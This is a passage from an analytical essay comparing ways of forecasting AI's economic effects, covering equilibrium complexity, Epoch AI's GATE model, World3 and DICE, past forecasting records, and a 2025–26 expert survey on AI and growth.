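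For a ten-year forecast, these limits are mostly too loose to help. If GDP grew by 15 percent a year, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, energy use would quadruple in a decade even with no gains in efficiency, far short of 500 times. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 are both far inside the limits, so physics can't help choose between them. Estimates of doubling times are more useful. Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling of electricity implies growth of about 19 percent a year, so his model allows the extreme scenario's pace but not a doubling of the economy every few months.

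### Whether anybody can compute an equilibrium

Most of the models described so far assume that an economy reaches an equilibrium, in which prices match supply and demand for every good at once. The models have only a few kinds of goods, so they are easy to solve. But they represent an economy with millions of goods, in which some process has to find the equilibrium prices.

Computer scientists have studied the similar problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose at random. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD.

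Suppose you start at one end of a trail and have to find the other, but each signpost shows only the next stop and the previous one. The trail must end somewhere, but its length can double each time the problem gets slightly bigger, and nobody knows a method that always avoids such a long walk. Xi Chen, Dimitris Paparas and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2013 that finding even approximate equilibrium prices can be just as hard if consumers can't easily replace one good with another.

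More computing power, which some models that combine several fields treat as a limit on growth, helps little with a problem whose number of steps grows exponentially. Suppose that finding the prices of *n* goods takes 2ⁿ steps. With 100 goods, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about 40,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster needs about 40 years, but with ten more goods it also needs about 40,000.

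The proofs apply to markets as much as to planners. A computer could simulate the traders, so if no computer can find the prices in a reasonable time, the traders can't reliably find them either.

Robert Axtell had suggested a way around this in *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005). Instead of waiting for one set of prices, traders in his model meet in small groups, swap goods whenever everybody in the group gains, and stop when no such swaps are left. The computation this takes grows only polynomially (like *n*² rather than 2ⁿ). However, people pay different prices for the same thing, and who ends up rich depends partly on who met whom. The traders therefore solve an easier problem than the one economists usually pose. A forecast of total output might still hold if this process replaced the standard equilibrium. But the second welfare theorem, which lets economists leave fairness to taxes,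 applies to the standard equilibrium, which these traders don't reach.

A planner who knew what everybody owned and wanted could run Axtell's procedure on a computer, so his result doesn't show that markets are better than planning. Decentralised trade has the advantage only if the planner can't get that information.

The hardness proofs also concern the worst case. They imply that no known fast method works for every economy, but one might still work for typical economies. The simplex method, which firms have long used to schedule production, takes exponentially many steps on specially constructed examples but usually solves real problems quickly. Fast methods can find market prices if each consumer's elasticity of substitution between goods is constant and at least ½, while Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis proved hardness for values below ½. Their theorem covers people who trade goods they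 already have, so it doesn't settle what happens when firms also decide what to produce. Using these results in a forecast would require measuring whether real economies resemble the hard cases.

### Hayek's planner with an AI

Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning was more about information than calculation. In 1945 he replied to economists who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole country. He argued that no planner could ever gather the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and much of it is hard to put into words.

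Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research, ask whether AI undermines this argument. They model a headquarters and some local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. If a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood can't leave her head, it is always better for her to own the café, because she then benefits from what she learns even if she falls out with the chain. AI can record and transfer such knowledge, and it can process much more of it than a human head office can. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

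λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of managers and K is the number of cafés that headquarters can coordinate at once. Coordination multiplies the yield of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, she could get a fraction α of the uncoordinated yield. With 100 cafés, a capacity of 10 and α = 0.2, coordination would have to make effort 12 times as productive. If AI raises the capacity to 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

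Their evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office decides what each store stocks. Single-shop firms' share of American retail sales fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These examples show that computers help firms centralise repetitive decisions. They are much weaker evidence about planning an economy, because Walmart buys its goods, buildings and labour at prices set outside the company. Ludwig von Mises had argued before Hayek that without private owners, factories and machines would have no real market prices, so a planner for the whole economy would have to do without them.

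Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several objections to their forecast. AI may handle rare situations badly, and some decisions can't wait for a signal to reach a distant controller. People may also want humans to make certain decisions, and the law may require it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI and communications keep improving.

Their formula treats each café as a separate unit of work, so ten times the computing power coordinates ten times as many cafés. This seems right for restocking shelves, where one café's order hardly affects another's. But if the best plan for each café depends on the plans of all the others, as in the hard cases of the equilibrium problem, ten times the computing power might add only three cafés.

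The planning problem may also grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI agents would increase the number of situations a planner has to foresee. If firms and households also have AI systems that react to the plan and to one another, a planner could gain on them only by adding computing power faster than they do.

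## Models that combine several fields in one set of equations

An integrated assessment model joins sub-models from several fields, so that the results of one become inputs to the next. Climate economists built the best-known examples, which link the economy to the atmosphere. Such a model seems to offer both the breadth of integrative analysis and the written assumptions of a narrow model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is an attempt to do this for AI by joining the engineering of AI systems to the economics of growth. Anyone can change its settings and rerun it on a website.

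### From investment to automation and back

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute, the number of calculations available for training and running AI, adjusted for better software. If new software gets the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles. Investors can buy more chips or fund research into better chips or better software. Better software speeds up every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only the chips bought afterwards. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier model that made this distinction.

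Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and progress stops at a ceiling. The default ceiling is 100,000 times the 2025 efficiency per dollar for chips and 10,000 times for software. Buying chips quickly also costs extra, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. By default, expanding the world's stock of chips by half in one year costs 3.75 times the chips' normal price, and doubling it costs 10 times.

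The second module converts effective compute into automation. Epoch AI ranks the economy's tasks by difficulty and assumes that AI could do the easiest 10 percent in 2025. Once training passes a threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all. Letting a trained system think for longer can make up for some missing training, up to a factor of about 300.

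The amount of training needed for full automation is very uncertain. The default is 10³⁶·⁵ calculations, which comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Epoch AI's documentation puts the current trend at five tenfold increases a decade. If effective compute kept to that pace, without any extra investment from faster growth, the dates would be:

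| Calculations needed for full automation | AI starts taking over more tasks | AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2027 | 2035 |
| 10³⁶·⁵ | 2030 | 2042 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2034 | 2051 |

Running the AI also takes computing power. Replacing one worker takes 10¹⁵ calculations a year at the easiest task and 10²⁴ at the hardest. Epoch AI estimates that 10²⁸ calculations a year were available in 2025, enough to do the work of ten trillion people at the easiest task or ten thousand at the hardest.

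The third module adds AI workers to human ones and combines them with buildings, machines and, optionally, land. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and different kinds of investment to give a typical household the best stream of consumption over time. More output leaves more to invest in AI, which completes the feedback loop.

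A computer searches for the planner's best choices because no formula gives them. It starts with a guess at five decisions a year for 160 years, 800 numbers in total, and adjusts them until it can't find an improvement.

### What drives the results

Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Actual investment in computing power was around $200 billion the year before. In the model, the world economy then grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

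The planner spends this much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and if AI could produce that much extra output, spending $25 trillion to get there a year sooner would pay for itself. Unlike real investors, the planner also knows for certain that full automation will come.

Growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do only about 30 percent of tasks. That surprised Potlogea and Ho, because bottlenecks are the usual reason for doubting forecasts of very fast growth. The equations show why the bottlenecks turn out to be weak. Suppose AI workers become unlimited in the tasks AI can do. The combined workforce then grows to the following multiples of its original size:

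| Share of tasks AI can do | People move to the other tasks | People can't move | People move, with the strictest bottlenecks GATE allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 16 |

Bottlenecks matter much less if workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, where labor is short. But the gain from automating a fixed share of tasks is limited. With 30 percent of tasks automated, even infinitely many AI workers can only multiply the workforce by 2.5, so growth of 20 percent a year can't last unless more tasks are automated.

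Epoch AI built three optional additions to its model to make the results less extreme. In the first, AI firms capture only part of the value of their research. In the second, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do. In the third, displaced workers can't switch tasks. With all three turned on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. With only the first two, investment in 2025 falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, and investors' uncertainty causes nearly all of that fall.

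Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they allow that investors may be accounting for something GATE leaves out. That explanation seems at least as good. The high investment chosen by GATE's planner depends on the assumption that full automation is possible at a known cost. Many investors doubt that assumption, and the result can't tell us whether they are wrong.

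Their broader conclusion, that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen, is easier to accept. Still, the stability of the growth result across settings is weaker evidence than it looks. Levins trusted results that held under different simplifying assumptions, but GATE's runs change the numbers and mostly keep the same assumptions, including that AI perfectly replaces people at each task it can do and that software can do physical work without robots.

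According to Epoch AI, the four inputs that matter most are the computing power needed for full automation, how early partial automation begins, how much research improves chips, and how much it improves software. The first two determine the dates in the table of years above. In the documentation, software progress speeds up if the return to research is above 1, and slows down even as investment rises if the return is below 1. The documentation gives a default return of 1.25, but the two exponents in the technical paper imply 0.44 because the paper measures research in working hours for one and in dollars for the other. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Epoch AI published every number and its derivation, but few will check more than forty of them.

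### What GATE leaves out

Epoch AI gives a long list of what GATE omits. The model has no technological progress outside AI, so AI never speeds up medicine or materials science. It also leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work for people, and the distinction between thinking and physical tasks. It has no competing firms and no markets, so it has no prices, wages or interest rates. Epoch AI expects the model to predict poorly near full automation and afterwards. In the simulation, for example, training stops once AI can do everything people do, because there is nothing left to automate.

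Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed GATE, considered this last kind of omission fatal. He thought GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, including AI that could find new ways to build chip factories. Its fastest preset scenario was much slower than the one he considers most likely, and he doubted that changing the settings could make up for the difference. Golub worried that the elasticity between tasks never changes. He expects AI to help experienced staff at first and perhaps manage them eventually, and he thinks many of the qualitative results could be fragile if the elasticity changed.

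GATE leaves out politics and ownership, though Epoch AI lists neither among the model's limitations. A benevolent planner makes every decision and a single typical household consumes the proceeds, so the model has no elections, expropriation or differences in wealth. It therefore can't be used to answer Trammell and Patel's question of who will be rich, or to predict whether wages will rise or fall. The omission may affect the growth results too. Potlogea and Ho suggest that actual investment may be so low because investors expect regulation or heavy taxes. Golub adds that AI research can cause harms such as political instability, so slowing it might be good for society. A planner who ignores those harms will favor faster research than one who counts them.

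### The Limits to Growth and its critics

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model called World3 that joined population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the run that continues existing trends, industry uses up the resources that are easy to extract, spends a growing share of its capital on extracting the rest, and collapses during the twenty-first century. Food production and population fall too. Doubling the initial stock of resources lets industry grow for longer, but pollution then causes the collapse.

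The economist William Nordhaus criticized this kind of modelling in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". The article was about a simpler model, from which World3 developed, that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had published in *World Dynamics*. Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in it, and said Forrester had taken none of them from data. In Forrester's equations a higher standard of living raises the birth rate, but richer countries have lower birth rates. Nordhaus also showed that the model's forecasts were very different if technology kept improving or if producers could switch to other resources.

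Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the birth-rate equation. It describes the effect of living standards with everything else held constant, while the figures for rich and poor countries mix several effects together. This is a fair point about the equation, but the data are still missing. If anything, it shows how hard they would be to get, because other conditions always vary too.

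In 2008 Graham Turner compared World3's runs with thirty years of data and found that the run that continued existing trends fitted quite well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, using newer data, found the closest fits in two other runs, one with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline. The runs hardly differ before about 2020, so fifty years of data can't show which of them, if any, is right about the rest of the century.

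GATE's different paths to full automation raise the same difficulty. Its optional addition for uncertain investors uses several versions of the future that are identical until AI stops improving in all but one of them, so until then an observer couldn't tell which one was happening. A mismatch between the model and real data is more informative. GATE's figure of $25 trillion for 2025 was dozens of times what firms actually spent. Potlogea and Ho treat that figure as what the world should have spent, but a forecaster who wants to know what will happen needs a theory of why the world spent so much less.

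### A price for a tonne of carbon

Nordhaus later developed a model of this type himself, DICE, starting in the early 1990s. In DICE, economic output produces carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. As in GATE, a planner chooses how much to consume and invest. The planner in DICE also chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions. Comparing runs of DICE with and without one extra tonne of carbon dioxide gives the damage that the tonne does, which economists call the social cost of carbon.

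In 2010 a group of American government agencies averaged DICE and two similar models to produce an official figure for use in regulation. The result depended heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which the agencies marked down future damage:

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in a century | Damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $8.46 | $35 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $21 |
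| 5% | $0.76 | $5 |

The economist Robert Pindyck concluded in a 2013 article that we can learn "very little" about climate policy from such models. He argued that the discount rate is arbitrary, that the formulas for damage have no basis in theory or data, and that the models can't account for a catastrophe, the outcome he thought mattered most. In his view, the models create an illusion of precise knowledge.

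DICE's damage formula shows what he meant. In the 2016 version, the loss is about 0.24 percent of output times the square of the warming in °C, or 2.1 percent at 3 °C and 8.5 percent at 6 °C. A formula that used the fourth power but gave the same loss at 3 °C would give a loss of 34 percent at 6 °C. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6 °C, so we can't tell from data which formula is closer to the truth.

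Defenders replied that regulators can't avoid using a number. American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and an agency that leaves out carbon in effect values it at zero. A federal appeals court had already rejected this for fuel-economy standards, ruling that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero." The defenders also argued that critics can at least see a model's assumptions. Pindyck wanted to ask experts directly about the chance and cost of a catastrophe, but experts' reasons are harder to inspect than a discount rate. He still accepted the official figure as a rough starting point for a carbon tax.

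Later events mostly support the defenders. Critics could see the discount rate and the damage formulas, so they argued about them, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published a new central estimate of $190, using a discount rate of 2 percent and newer research on damage. The revision also supports Pindyck, because a ninefold increase suggests the official figure was less precise than it looked.

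### What another equation costs

Forrester argued in 1961 that models should include variables nobody has measured, because leaving one out amounts to giving it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong." An appeals court later reasoned similarly about carbon emissions.

The argument is strong when the modeller knows roughly how large the effect is, but weaker when the number is a pure guess, because the guess then affects everything connected to it. If a forecast multiplies independent inputs that are each typically wrong by a factor of two, it will typically be wrong by a factor of four with four inputs and by a factor of sixteen with sixteen. This is one likely reason simple methods have often forecast better than complex ones.

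Combined models are also harder to check, even when their assumptions are published. Trying a low, middle and high value for each of Acemoglu's four inputs takes 81 calculations, while doing the same for forty of GATE's parameters would take about 12 billion billion runs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an AI coding tool to rebuild GATE from the published paper in February of that year. The copy worked as a website but gave much lower growth than the original, and the staff member guessed that a person who already knew the paper would need several days to rebuild the model.

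Modellers could add politics to GATE by using the rule from the formal model of elites and revolts described earlier, in which an elite pays people just enough to make a revolt not worthwhile. But they would have to estimate how much a person could gain by revolting against a government with AI police. No data exist on this, and the estimate would largely determine the forecast of who gets the income. Epoch AI's modellers could defend leaving politics out, but a reader who sees chips, heat limits, research and growth in one simulation may assume that anything missing is minor.

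In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one where AI agents can replace people and copy themselves. He ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, which accounts for uncertainty about the inputs' values but not about factors the model leaves out. On average, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year until 2045. The most important input was the computing power needed to run an agent.

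His equations leave out safety, the costs of transition and the distribution of income. He calculated that giving up AI agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the benefits he left out, such as safety and stability, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. Readers can judge for themselves whether those benefits are worth that much. The threshold depends on the growth model and on his assumption that the agents are safe and work as intended.

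*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) makes similar assumptions in modeling rivalry between countries. A leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. The follower catches up in some runs, but in others the leader earns more and reinvests it, so a modest lead grows until catching up is practically impossible. This sometimes happens even without AI improving itself. The follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small. The model leaves out misuse and loss of control, so the leader always keeps control of its AI.

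## Which approach has forecast better

Nobody has directly tested narrow models against integrative analysis. The closest evidence comes from studies designed for other purposes, which tested trade models, forecasting methods and political experts. The evidence on AI consists of several collections of forecasts, most of which can't be checked for years, and a short run of productivity data.

### Tests of past forecasts

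The economist Timothy Kehoe tested narrow models in "An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA" (2005). The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had built detailed models of many industries to predict how much trade would grow. Kehoe compared three prominent models with what happened to trade between 1988 and 1999. One of them, by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, did as follows (trade is relative to GDP):

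| | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's exports | 4% | 53% |
| Canada's imports | 4% | 58% |
| American exports | 3% | 19% |
| American imports | 2% | 30% |
| Mexico's exports | 51% | More than doubled |
| Mexico's imports | 34% | 51% |

The model correctly predicted the direction of every change but got the size of nearly all of them wrong. For Canada, it predicted less than a tenth of the growth. NAFTA didn't cause all of that growth, so the table overstates the error somewhat. But Kehoe also found that the models were poor at predicting which industries would gain most. Much of the new trade was in goods the three countries had hardly traded before, whereas the models assumed countries would mainly trade more of what they already traded.

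The mistake of leaving out new products matters for AI because Acemoglu's ten-year estimate makes it too. Economists were able to correct it without political theory or physics. In 2015 Kehoe, Jack Rossbach and Kim Ruhl predicted each industry's growth from the share of its exports made up of barely traded goods. Their method did much better on NAFTA than the original models, though they already knew what had gone wrong with those models.

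Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed a much wider range of forecasts in "Simple versus complex forecasting" (2015). They called a method simple if the people using the forecast could understand how it worked. They found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

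Simple methods don't always forecast better. In the 2020 M5 competition to forecast Walmart's sales, the best machine-learning methods beat the simple benchmarks by more than 20 percent, but they had years of daily sales to learn from. A model of the economy after AGI has no such record, so each extra parameter is another guess. That counts against models like GATE, which has forty or more parameters, and against long chains of integrative reasoning.

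In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made forecasts about politics and economics over about two decades. They typically estimated how likely it was that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted each one a little. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat both groups.

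Tetlock's evidence favours holding several views, each with limited weight, over relying on a single argument, whether that argument uses one economic model or draws on several disciplines. Foxes draw on many fields, but their better record does not clearly support integrative analysis. Somebody who follows considerations through five disciplines to one dramatic conclusion can be as much of a hedgehog as an economist who applies one growth model to everything. The foxes' habits are closer to Karnofsky's cluster thinking, or to Rodrik's advice to keep many models and choose among them.

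Few of these tests covered a change as large as AGI would bring. Most of the quantities in them changed slowly, and extending a trend works well when the trend continues. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year for nineteen decades and by 15 percent a year in the twentieth. Someone who always forecasts 2 percent will have an average error of 0.65 percentage points, against 2.45 points for someone who always forecasts 4 percent. But the 2 percent forecaster will be wrong by 13 points in the decade when a good forecast would have mattered most.

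The collapse of the Soviet Union was one such break. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham quotes the economist John Horton's remark that many of the best post-war economists were far less accurate about the Soviet Union's path than an ordinary member of the John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist group. Hedgehogs sometimes foresee what everyone else misses, but Tetlock found that they also raise many false alarms.

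### What economists forecast for AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2026) is the largest study of this kind for AI. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

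Participants gave unconditional forecasts for the American economy and then forecasts for three scenarios. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
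- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios chances of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The median economist nevertheless expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, about as fast as in the preceding five years. That is still higher than most official and private forecasts, since eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

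The 2.5 percent is consistent with the economists' other answers. They expected growth of 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid, and weighting these by the chances gives 2.5. So the puzzle lies in the 3.3. The economists' median forecasts for around 2050 show the same pattern:

| | Recent | Unconditional forecast | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
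| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 40% | 62% |

These changes are large, though Karger and colleagues find historical parallels for those in growth, labour force participation and wealth. GDP grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. The economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent, presumably because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They also expected the economy to be 25 percent larger than in their unconditional forecast, but the median household to be only 7 percent richer.

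Other groups gave similar answers. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the median forecast was 4 percent growth among superforecasters and 5.3 percent among AI experts (company staff and policy researchers together). No group's median was close to the 10 to 30 percent growth that some AI developers and economists have discussed.

The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In a post with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds that some participants raised war, social collapse and existential risk, and that a few of those who expected fast growth thought the United States might no longer exist. So some participants did consider what Kulveit says economists ignore, but the survey asked for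 a growth rate, which is a poor way to express such outcomes.

Participants also judged six policies. Economists preferred narrow measures, while the public supported broad ones as well:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
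| Guaranteed federal job | 14% | 57% |

The two groups expected much the same growth and employment, so different forecasts don't explain the gap. Economists thought a basic income would cut labour force participation by two percentage points and leave growth unchanged. Karger and colleagues asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the table doesn't show what economists would support if AI progressed rapidly.

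### Whether they disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had collected published forecasts and concluded that people disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Imagine picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then one growth rate from the range that economist thinks possible. The results vary for four reasons:

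| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree with one another about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will come about | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will come about | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues rejected Cunningham's conclusion because disagreement about the economy (16.1 percent) is far larger than disagreement about AI (0.3 percent). They concede that participants may have imagined different things under the same scenario, which would inflate the 16.1 percent figure.

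Another problem is that the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, and economists disagreed widely about how likely those were. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress at 17 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more. But they expected growth in the two scenarios to differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so counting this as disagreement about AI would move only about 2 of the 16 points.

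The more important limitation is that the 0.3 percent depends on the economists' own view that AI hardly affects growth, because people who hold that view can disagree about AI progress without disagreeing much about growth. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance, another gives it 20 percent, and both think it would add one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 12 points, their forecasts would differ by about 1.6 points. The calculation describes these economists' beliefs well, but it can't show whether AI's capabilities matter for growth.

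The two studies also cover different people. Cunningham's list includes forecasts by AI company insiders, some of whom expect growth of 10 to 30 percent a year. Karger and colleagues' decomposition compares only economists. Economists may well disagree with one another mainly about the economy, but with AI developers about both the economy and AI progress.

### Why rapid AI changes the forecasts so little

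Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, finds the survey's small response to rapid AI hard to reconcile with standard models. Suppose AI can do everything people can, and there are as many AI workers as human ones, doubling every year. If labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, even with no new factories. Cunningham's draft says output would rise by a third each year, which is less than his example implies.

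He then considers the economists' main objection, that adoption takes time. He assumes that the economy closes half of any gap between potential and actual output in 20 years, or about 3.4 percent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles annually, actual output nearly triples in five years. If the economy instead closes 3.4 percent of the *proportional* gap each year, output rises by only 40 percent in five years. But after 20 years it is still more than 50 times as large, while growth of 3.5 percent a year would only double it. Slow adoption can therefore explain the economists' forecast for 2030 but not their forecast for 2050.

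Something else must hold growth down, and its strength can be roughly estimated. By Cunningham's reading of the survey, rapid progress adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth compared with slow progress, so GDP in 2050 is about 45 percent larger. In a task model with an elasticity of substitution of ½, making a share *s* of all tasks free multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)², so a 45 percent gain corresponds to AI doing 17 percent of tasks for free. If AI did half of all tasks for free, output would quadruple, and in the rapid-progress scenario AI outperforms people at most tasks.

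The economists' answers about generative AI suggest that they pictured something like the assistants of 2023, used much more widely, and not machines that work on their own. The survey's wording may have encouraged this, because it asked about hours "assisted" by AI. They expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of work hours in 2050. If it saved 27 percent of that time, the figure Acemoglu took from early experiments, the same output would take about 17 percent fewer hours. Spread over 25 years, that adds 0.7 points to annual growth, which is fairly close to the one point the economists added to their forecast.

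Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post by one of the superforecasters who took part, suggests that participants may also have implicitly assumed that AI stops improving in 2030, when the scenarios end. The blogger's own forecast was 32 percent growth a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80 percent chance of between 11 and 85 percent. The blogger thinks it is a mistake to treat what AI can do and how fast it spreads as separate questions, since capable AI could found companies that replace slow adopters.

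Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied too heavily on history, because the survey displayed past data prominently beside each question. Selection may also have affected the forecasts, since they invited 4,866 experts and used the answers of 121. Only 30 of the invited AI company staff completed the survey, out of 2,209 according to the blogger. Those who expected the most dramatic changes may have been too busy to spend eight hours on it.

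The economists could still be right. They may have judged that law, politics, shortages or human preferences, which the equations leave out, would hold growth down. If so, they should have been very unsure, and mostly they weren't. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress was 1 to 7 percent. Cunningham points out that if participants thought AGI might either raise or lower GDP, their low-end forecasts should have fallen. For 2030, the low-end forecast was instead higher in the rapid scenario (1.2 percent) than unconditionally (1.0 percent).

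### Forecasts that state their conditions

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 can be used to check whether people's beliefs about AI fit their beliefs about the economy. The researchers asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs. They put the median answers into their model, and the result was close to their middle scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is about 8 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

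That would add at least one percentage point to growth each year. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent, the same as the recent average. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that people don't work out what their views on AI imply for GDP. A narrow model is useful for showing this, even if its forecast is wrong. The gap could also mean that people sensibly allow for obstacles the model leaves out, although probably few of them have thought about it in those terms.

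Economists have turned the complaint about implicit assumptions back on AI developers. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they argue that growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, because such models need five conditions that nobody states:

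- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

They consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and ask readers to think about income levels instead of growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent multiplies it by 10 in 15 years and by 100 in 30. Most people who would readily accept "15 percent growth" would hesitate at a hundredfold increase in income.

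Moll and Imas claim too much when they say that all five conditions have to hold for growth to be fast. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 even though faster research adds less than 1 percent to productivity. Korinek and colleagues' model depends on the first three conditions but not the last. Moll and Imas may still be right that the first three are unlikely. But listing requirements makes any outcome look improbable, as Yudkowsky warned. An economy could also grow quickly with one of the conditions only partly met.

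Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 on Moll's view against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise has to be above the previous peak, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent.

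A bet forces both sides to define their terms, which most essays about explosive growth don't do. But the bet tests less than it seems to, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, even though the essay's central claim would then be false.
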